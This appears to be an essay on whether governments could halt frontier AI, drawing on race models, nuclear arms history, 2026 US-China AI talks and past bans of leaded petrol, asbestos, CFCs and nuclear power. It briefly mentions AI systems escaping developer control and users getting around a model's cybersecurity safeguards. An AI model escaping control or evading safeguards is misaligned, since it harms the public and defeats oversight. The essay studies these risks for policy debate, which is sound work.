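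Claude Mythos Preview led Amodei to argue for both restraint and competition. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In June, Amodei published an essay citing the model as evidence that a government agency should be able to block dangerous AI. The same essay compared a country with advanced AI fighting one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen, and urged democracies to share supply chains and keep chips from their adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this worldview "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

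A leader may be right to conclude that AI is both dangerous and decisive, since nuclear weapons were both. But a leader who believes this still has to choose whether to race or hold back.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms itself for protection makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm as well. All of them can end up with more weapons but no more security, even if none wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

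It is hard to tell whether an AI model is meant for defense or attack. A model that finds flaws in America's power grid so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in China's. Chinese officials who learn of the model cannot know how it will be used, so they have a reason to train their own. American officials then have the same worry about the Chinese model.

A security dilemma gives more reason for hope than the prisoner's dilemma that PauseAI describes. In a security dilemma, each country might prefer to stop if it could be sure the other had stopped too, so reliable inspection might be enough to get both to stop, without the sanctions PauseAI wants.

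### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

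A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × se/μ.
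- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster, so it loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. In this race, a team that drops all its precautions gains twice as much as the largest possible difference in capability, so recklessness matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more, which produce these chances of disaster:

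| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 0.5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster because each one is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster. Enmity also raises the risk because teams will take more risks to avoid losing to someone they hate.

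Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the risk in two ways. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it cuts precautions. And when everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. But if enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the third row of the table shows.

These percentages are not forecasts for AI, because the model has a single winner and teams that cannot negotiate. Most teams cut corners even though they all understand the danger perfectly, because none of them can make the others slow down. This is the model's most troubling feature for the visibility argument.

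### What luck changes

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on the race's "decisiveness", m, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

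Risk usually rises with decisiveness (m), meaning how strongly a lead determines who wins. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and a 98 per cent chance when m is 20. If luck decides most of the outcome, a state gains little by cutting safety, so it stays careful.

Public knowledge of capabilities is also less harmful when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when the decisiveness parameter, m, is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

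Early work on the atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to build it. AI companies now use "scaling laws" to predict how much a model will improve with more computing power. If those predictions are reliable, the AI race may have become more decisive too.

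Emery-Xu and colleagues then assumed that the loser's work could cause a disaster too, which made the race even more dangerous. Each state now bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version probably describes AI better, since a system could escape from the company in second place as easily as from the leader.

### Demonstrations that led to racing

The Soviet Union had a small atomic programme during the Second World War. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The country tested its first bomb four years later.

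Fear after Hiroshima also led to a serious plan for restraint. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and inspect every country. No state could veto punishments for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both positions were understandable, since the Americans did not want to disarm before they could check on the Soviets, and the Soviets did not want to stop their own bomb work while only the Americans knew how to build one. The Soviet Union refused to support the plan in December, and it was never adopted.

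President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months later.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about his missiles, hoping that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed him. The Americans had seen that Soviet rockets worked but had no way to count them, so they built missiles as fast as they could to catch up. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

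Secrecy can prevent a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals, who did not know how far the programme had got. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case and the missile race to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

AI has had two "Sputnik moments". In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat China's best player, Ke Jie. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee credits the matches with making China take AI seriously, but a national plan takes longer than two months to write, so the match against Ke can hardly have prompted it.

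In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a much lower cost. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. Americans learned from R1 that a rival was close, not that AI was dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader who knows a rival is close cuts precautions. But Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in his first week in office, before the market fell, so DeepSeek probably strengthened a policy he had already chosen.

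### When danger creates demand for more AI

Fear of AI can also lead a government to speed up its development. Some cyber defenders need models as good as the attackers', so each improvement in hacking gives them a reason to want a better model. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic proposed using AI to repair software weaknesses on a much larger scale. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

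The US government did show some restraint after Mythos Preview. In June the White House banned two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. But *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in the same month Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. Neither step limited the training of more powerful models.

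Beijing's response is harder to interpret. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own. That looks like racing, but American export controls would have given them a reason to do it even without Mythos.

The need for defence is a good argument against halting the use of AI, but a weaker one against halting training. Suppose attackers get a model as good as today's best in four months. Defenders who already have today's best model can spend those months using it to find and repair flaws. If every country stopped training, attackers' models would get no better than today's best, and defenders could continue making repairs. If only the United States stopped, Chinese models would eventually find flaws that American ones could not. Bessent's argument therefore counts far more against an American halt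 to training than against a joint one, although secret training in either country would reduce that difference.

### Noticing the power before the risk

Some people who want to slow AI worry that alerting governments to it could backfire. A government that has barely noticed advanced AI treats it like any other industry, and may restrict it because voters fear for their jobs or their children. But leaders who have realised that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, and do not yet take loss of control seriously, see China as the threat and race against it. A government that fully understands the danger of losing control has the strongest reason to stop.

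According to this argument, growing awareness leads governments through a "valley of doom", in which things get worse before they get better. A disaster could push a government into the valley if officials blamed a hostile state for it.

National security could also be a reason to slow down, if officials decided that superintelligence would threaten the state even if their own country built it. But that reasoning is fragile, because an official who suspects that China has a hidden data centre may conclude that the United States must race.

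The argument is a sketch, and nobody has measured the valley it describes. It also treats awareness as one quantity, though a leader may have separate opinions about how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether people can control it. He could learn of the power and the danger at the same time, especially if the same company executives describe both. Even so, the argument fits Trump's position in September 2026 fairly well.

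### Trump's refusal

On 13 September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports three reasons for his position: slowing down could give China the lead, the critics were warning of things that would not happen, and winning would itself help deal with the risks. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. The next day he called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them.

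Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks said that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slowed down alone would also lose ground to China, so his advice is hard to reconcile with Trump's main argument.

Some people reply to the argument about China that if the United States is well ahead, it can slow down for a while without losing its lead. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. But open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a lead in chips may not protect the United States during a pause of several years.

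Another reply is that the United States could pause together with China. Amodei wants negotiations with Beijing, and Chinese leaders say they want to cooperate on the risks. The two countries could keep competing over chips, exports and weapons while agreeing that neither will build an AI that people cannot control. These replies do not require the United States to stop alone, though they may seem naive to someone who expects China to cheat.

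Trump's case depends more on his view of the danger than on his view of China. Suppose a president values American success at 100, Chinese success at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both countries race, the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the winner causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time. If the United States slows down alone, its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent, but its own risk of causing a disaster falls to 5 per cent. If both slow down, the United States keeps its 80 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 5 per cent whoever wins.

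| | Expected value with the risks above | Expected value if there is no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 62 | 88 |
| The United States slows down alone | 62 | 70 |
| Both slow down | 84 | 88 |

With these invented numbers, even a president who badly wants to beat China should be indifferent between racing and slowing down alone, and should much prefer a joint slowdown. If he believes there is no risk, he should race rather than slow down alone, and he gains nothing from a joint slowdown. Evidence that convinced Trump of the danger could therefore change his policy without changing his opinion of China.

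### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaders who had seen the danger held back, at least in part.

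The crisis was only one cause of the treaty. Governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and parents had been alarmed for years about radioactive fallout in milk, so the policy was ready when the crisis opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

The treaty also left out underground tests. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test might look like an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow. So they banned the tests they could detect and went on testing underground for decades.

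The treaty is a limited precedent for halting AI. It greatly reduced fallout, the harm that had frightened the public, but the two countries kept designing and building new warheads. A similar AI treaty might ban the release of dangerous models but let companies keep training them in private.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not yet limited its development. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced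 models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed people must always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

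VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves 300 targets an hour from a model-generated list might satisfy the agreement without exercising much judgement.

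Competition continued that week. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also called for care.

Contacts between the two armed forces have also grown. Defence officials held talks on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such arrangements could prevent an accident from becoming a war, and they might also build the trust that a halt would require. The superpowers' communications link came shortly before the test ban, but they kept building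 warheads for more than two decades while the link was open.

### What separates restraint from racing

| Event | Did leaders fear the technology itself? | Were the rivals balanced? | Could they check on each other? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945–46 | Partly | No, only one had the bomb | No | Racing, despite a plan for control |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Very little | Roughly, but Americans feared they were behind | No | Racing |
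| DeepSeek, 2025 | Very little | Roughly | No | More pressure to race |
| Cuba and the test ban, 1962–63 | Yes | Each could devastate the other | Only for tests above ground | A ban on the tests they could detect |
| US–China AI talks, 2026 | Xi speaks of the risks, Trump mostly dismisses them | Close in models, but the United States leads in chips | Not yet | Talks alongside racing |

A few famous cases suggest, but cannot prove, that restraint is more likely when leaders fear the technology itself and not only the rival who has it. After Sputnik, Americans feared what the Soviet Union would do with its rockets, so building better American rockets seemed to be the answer. Fear of nuclear fallout gave leaders more reason for restraint, because building more bombs could not protect anyone from it.

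In the race models, rivals who have not reached an agreement take the greatest risks when they are close, because a small sacrifice of safety could decide who wins. But if they agree to stop, being close means that neither has to accept permanent inferiority, as Stalin would have had to in 1946. A rough balance is enough for this. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but neither country could expect to win a nuclear war.

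A wide gap between rivals is not reliably safer, because a desperate country with little chance of winning safely may gamble on a risky technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by the same team, in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

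The test ban is the best evidence that verification matters, because in the same year the same governments accepted a ban on tests they could detect and rejected one on tests they could not. A treaty to halt AI training would face the same difficulty, since neither the United States nor China can yet confirm that the other has stopped. Both might therefore continue training even if their presidents were frightened of AI.

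The balance may also disappear just as countries become afraid of the technology. If one country believed its AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, it might expect a permanent lead. It would then have the most to fear from the technology and the most to give up by agreeing to stop.

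## Which force prevailed with earlier technologies?

Nuclear weapons show how rival states behave, but no household or ordinary firm depended on them. Technologies that people used at work and at home are a better test of whether dependence or visible harm is stronger. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects expert accounts of when the first warnings about various hazards appeared and how people responded. It covers asbestos, and a second volume (2013) covers leaded petrol. Both substances took decades to ban.

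| Technology | First credible evidence or warning | Entrenchment at that time | What drew attention to the harm | When and how far it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | About 20 years of large-scale mining, over 100 products | Workers' deaths, then press and television reports from the 1960s | France banned it in 1997, and an EU ban followed in 1999 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25 | On sale for about two years by 1925 | Factory deaths in 1924, later tests on children | A pause in 1925–26, then off the US market by 1986 and banned in Europe by 2000 |
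| CFCs | 1974 | In worldwide use in spray cans and refrigerators | The ozone hole, 1985 | A treaty required cuts in 1987, and states agreed in 1990 to a phase-out |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973–74 (possible harm only) | A small number of laboratories | A public letter from scientists | Some experiments stopped in 1974, and most resumed in 1975 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018 | Hundreds in service, thousands on order | A second crash, March 2019 | Grounded worldwide, then cleared to fly in the US in November 2020 |
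| Social media | 2010s (still disputed) | More than a billion users | Leaked company research and parents' campaigns | Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts in December 2025 |

### Two fights over leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped its new engines from knocking. Scientists warned that the exhaust would poison people on busy streets. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a laboratory in New Jersey and left 35 others with severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of workers in straitjackets, and New York banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925, and the manufacturer suspended sales until a committee of scientists reported.

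This should have been a good time to stop, because the harm was dramatic, the fuel was new, and motorists could have used petrol blended with alcohol, which General Motors' chemist Thomas Midgley had praised in 1921. But sales soon resumed. The committee spent seven months studying 252 people, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

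The factory deaths had drawn attention to the danger of high concentrations of lead. Manufacturers could blame the deaths on careless workers and say that motorists would never be exposed to so much. The greater danger was slow damage to children's brains, which no committee could have found in seven months. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the conference that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public noticed. An AI accident could mislead people in the same way if it exposed a fault that developers know how to fix and left a more serious one hidden.

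By the early 1970s American cars were putting about 200,000 tonnes of lead into the air each year. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered reductions in 1973 and defended them successfully in court. By 1986 leaded petrol was off the American market, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. If the dependence argument were right, regulators should have had even less chance of success than in 1925.

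New evidence helped, but the car industry's interests had also changed. General Motors sold its stake in the lead business in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet a new clean air law. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so the largest car maker now needed unleaded petrol. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, remark bitterly that poisoning a technology seemed to matter more than poisoning people. Needleman was a party to this dispute, since the industry had attacked his research on lead and children's intelligence. His best-known study appeared in 1979, too late to explain the agency's 1973 order.

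The history of leaded petrol contradicts the simple claims that dependence prevents a late stop and that visible danger brings one about. Its use continued despite visible deaths when few people depended on it, and regulators ended it after almost every driver had come to rely on it.

### Asbestos and the delay before illness

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 a government study found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. *Too little too late*, a history of those controls, describes broad agreement among scholars that the controls came long after the hazards were understood.

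Asbestos can also cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears about 40 years after exposure. The delay hid the deaths and gave manufacturers a lasting excuse. Whenever workers fell ill, a company could say that they had breathed the dustier air of an earlier period and that its factories were now safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years. AI companies can make a similar claim about a fault in a model they have already replaced, although testers can examine the new model without waiting decades.

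By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the British government substantially tightened its rules only after Yorkshire Television broadcast a documentary in 1982 about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had worked in an asbestos plant for a few months and was dying of the disease. Scientists already knew the essential facts, so the film's main contribution was to show viewers a victim.

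The bans came later still, after most European use had ended. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, report that imports into the European Union stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980 but had fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. Visible harm eventually defeated the asbestos industry, but too slowly to prevent many deaths. By one Dutch estimate, a ban in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

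### CFCs and the ozone hole

Midgley also invented CFCs, gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Four years later the United States banned them as propellants in spray cans, according to a chronology from the University of Leicester.

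Before anyone had seen a hole in the ozone layer, a scientific theory was enough to stop a use that people could replace cheaply. Other uses continued, and the chemical industry resisted wider controls for about a decade.

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over the Antarctic was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFC production, and in 1990 they agreed to phase CFCs out completely. This looks like the clearest case of governments stopping a technology because its danger had become visible.

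The ozone hole may get too much credit for the international agreement on CFCs. The Open University's *The agreement to protect the ozone layer* notes that states reached the agreement before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some negotiators thought the hole played little part. Most scientists suspected CFCs from the start but were uncertain until expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found reactive chlorine over the Antarctic, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. A United Nations working group had been preparing an agreement since 1981.

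The CFC industry had also changed sides. DuPont, a leading producer, expected to profit from replacements and came to support international controls. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, then pressed for a strong treaty. The ozone hole probably made governments move faster, but people could also keep using refrigerators, with a different gas in them.

### Recombinant DNA, the 737 MAX and social media

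In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, about making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Nobody had been hurt, and only a few laboratories could do the work. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the experiments with safety precautions.

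That halt was easy to start because little depended on the technology, but it did not last. The researchers wanted to continue, they had found precautions they trusted, and no accident changed their minds. Resuming was probably the right decision rather than a failure of the halt, since the disasters they had feared did not follow.

The Boeing 737 MAX was already important to airlines when one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Regulators let the others keep flying. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States followed two days later. Investigators could see that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways, which made pilot error a less convincing explanation.

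The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost Boeing and airlines billions of dollars. But passengers could fly on other aircraft, so governments did not have to choose between accepting the danger and stopping air travel. Halting one faulty AI model would be similar. The Pentagon's removal of Claude was also similar, since officials had other models to use.

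Social media had more than a billion users before its possible harm to children became a major political issue. Researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. Campaigners made progress in 2021, when a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on teenagers. In December 2025, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

Dependence did not prevent that law, but it probably helps explain the law's limits. Adults, who vote and run businesses through the platforms, kept their accounts. An age limit is a real restriction, but it leaves almost all of the technology in use.

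### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

Nuclear power is a better test than any of these cases, because countries that depended on it to very different degrees learned of the same accident at about the same time. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. The 1986 shares come from International Energy Agency data in the UK Parliament's *Electricity generation*.

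| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 1986 | After Chernobyl | Nuclear share, 2010 (approximate) | After Fukushima, 2011 | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4.6% | Voters turned against nuclear power in 1987, and the last reactors closed by 1990 | 0% | Voters blocked a planned return | The government began preparing another return in 2025 |
| Japan | 24.9% | Kept building | Over 25% | Every reactor was offline by May 2012 | Restarts from 2015 |
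| West Germany (Germany in 2010) | 29.3% | Kept its reactors, but one major party turned against them | 22% | Eight of 17 reactors shut at once, the last in 2023 | None so far |
| France | 70.1% | Kept building | 75% | A 2015 law aimed to cut the share to 50% | Parliament dropped that target in 2023 |

What happened after Chernobyl fits the dependence argument. Only Italy gave up nuclear power, and it had the least to lose. In a referendum in November 1987, Italians voted by large majorities to remove legal support for new plants. The referendum did not cover closing the existing reactors, but the government closed them anyway.

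France, by contrast, came to rely more on nuclear power, which supplied 64.8 per cent of its electricity in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *List of Nations With Nuclear Plants*, and about 77 per cent in 1996, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status in 1996* (1997). Nuclear power kept French electricity cheap and earned more than five billion francs from exports in 1986. Closing the reactors would have meant replacing most of the country's electricity.

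West Germany fell in between. After Chernobyl, the governing Christian Democrats continued to support nuclear power, while the opposition Social Democrats decided that the country should abandon it. No reactor closed immediately because of the accident, but the Social Democrats, governing with the Greens, agreed on a gradual exit in 2000. Chernobyl may therefore have helped to close German reactors many years later, by changing what the Social Democrats wanted to do when they next won power.

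Nuclear projects already under way continued elsewhere too. Twenty-three new reactors came into service worldwide in 1986, and another 11 in the first seven months of 1987. Governments and utilities had ordered them years earlier and could not easily cancel them after the accident, so the number of new reactors was a poor guide to how much opinion had changed.

### Fukushima breaks the pattern

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany and Japan then stopped reactors on a large scale, which they had not done after Chernobyl, even though nuclear power still supplied more than a fifth of their electricity. Dependence alone therefore does not explain how they responded.

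Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months before the Fukushima accident. Within days of the accident her government ordered the oldest ones offline, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. An energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures by a few months.

Japan's halt was faster and more complete, although the national government never ordered all the reactors to shut down. Operators had to stop each reactor regularly for inspection, and after the Fukushima accident local and national authorities would not let the reactors restart. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two ran again for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear electricity from September 2013 until August 2015.

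Japan managed without nuclear power, which had supplied over a quarter of its electricity. It burned more imported gas, coal and oil, asked people to save power and paid higher fuel bills. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the idea that heavy use of a technology makes a halt impossible.

Dependence seems to have had more influence on how long a halt to nuclear power lasted than on whether one began, though with so few countries this may be a coincidence. In 2012 Japan's government announced that it wanted to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor abandoned the goal. Operators had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2024. Italy's exit, which cost far less, has lasted more than 35 years.

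### What else differed between the countries

Fukushima was a larger shock in Japan than in France. More than 100,000 people in Japan left their homes and the plant's operator lost the public's trust, while people in France watched the accident on television. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dependence on nuclear power. Chernobyl also affected countries unequally, because rain brought down much more fallout in some regions than in others.

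The countries also differed in what they could use instead of nuclear power. Coal supplied 55.8 per cent of West Germany's electricity in 1986, compared with 9.4 per cent of France's, so West Germany already had a large alternative. Italy could import electricity from its neighbours. Much of what it bought came from French reactors, so it still used nuclear power after giving up its own plants.

Politics may matter more than either dependence or the visibility of the danger. Germany had a strong Green party, and Merkel faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after Fukushima. Italy's constitution let citizens force a referendum. In France a state-owned company ran the reactors, the main parties supported them, and the civilian industry shared expertise with the nuclear weapons programme.

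The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A country whose voters distrusted nuclear power in the 1970s would have built fewer reactors and been readier to close them after an accident. Distrust would then explain both its low dependence and its decision to abandon nuclear power. Italy's nuclear share peaked at 4.64 per cent in 1986, according to IndexMundi's *Italy*, but had already reached 4.32 per cent in 1966. Such little growth over twenty years suggests that Italian support was weak well before Chernobyl.

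Other countries fit the pattern less well:

- The Netherlands got 6.3 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986, hardly more than Italy, and kept its reactors after Chernobyl. One still runs.
- Belgium got 67.1 per cent, nearly as much as France, yet in 2003 it passed a law to close every reactor by 2025. It closed most of them but repealed the law in 2025 and kept the two newest.
- Austria had finished its first nuclear plant but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in 1978. They did so before any of the famous accidents, and despite the money already spent.

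Low dependence thus allowed a country to leave but did not make it do so. Belgium decided to leave despite its high dependence, though that dependence may have helped to undo the decision.

Switzerland offers a cleaner comparison because the same voters decided on both new and existing nuclear plants on the same day. In September 1990 they approved a ten-year ban on building new plants but rejected a proposal to close the existing ones, which supplied about 40 per cent of the country's electricity. They were willing to stop expanding a service they would not give up. The choice was similar to that between halting the training of new AI models and halting the use of AI, except that new reactors do not make old ones obsolete, as new AI models can.

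### When a disaster leads to a treaty

A halt to frontier AI might need an international agreement, and national decisions about reactors say little about how states reach one. Some researchers on AI governance have compared past crises, including nuclear accidents, the ozone hole and pandemics, to find out when a warning shot produces such an agreement. They concluded that it is more likely to when five conditions already hold:

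- An established institution has the expertise and the standing to bring states together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments have political reasons to cooperate that outweigh their rivalries.
- A workable response is ready.

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl show the difference most clearly. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but they did not negotiate a treaty, because the accident had harmed no other country and had exposed faults that the United States could fix on its own.

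The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material to other countries, and its source was unmistakable. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the material two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted anything. The Soviet Union and its Western rivals already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts both sides trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Within five months of the accident, states had adopted two conventions, one on early warning of an accident and the other on helping the country affected.

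Most of these conditions are less favorable for AI than they were for Chernobyl. No AI agency has the standing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 1986. After an AI disaster, states could argue for months about whether the model, its developer or a hostile user was to blame, much as they argued about the origin of COVID-19. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate, nobody has direct power to enforce it, and the United States stayed out.

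However, international agreements do not necessarily halt a technology. The Chernobyl conventions did not close any reactors. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, yet US regulators approved no new reactors from then until 2012. The accident was not the only cause, since orders had already collapsed before it. Still, if only treaties are counted, Chernobyl looks like a success and Three Mile Island a failure, while judging by whether a country stopped building reactors might reverse that result.

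The five conditions also overlap, and they come from only a handful of well-known crises. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, even though the atomic agency still existed. The researchers chose crises with different outcomes, which is better than choosing only successes, and they call their conclusions a rough map. With so few cases, nobody can tell which condition matters most or whether all five are necessary.

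### The cases nobody remembers

According to its second volume, the European Environment Agency's project aims to show how damaging it can be to neglect precaution. That is a reasonable purpose for a book of lessons, but it led to a selection of histories that favours hazards people ignored for too long. A reader could easily conclude that early warnings almost always fail.

Suppose scientists raise credible worries about 100 new technologies. Companies abandon 60 of them early, 25 turn out to be safe, and 15 spread widely and do great harm. A historian who studies only those 15 will find that early warnings failed every time. But warnings may have helped stop as many as 60 others, most of which nobody writes about because no harm occurred.

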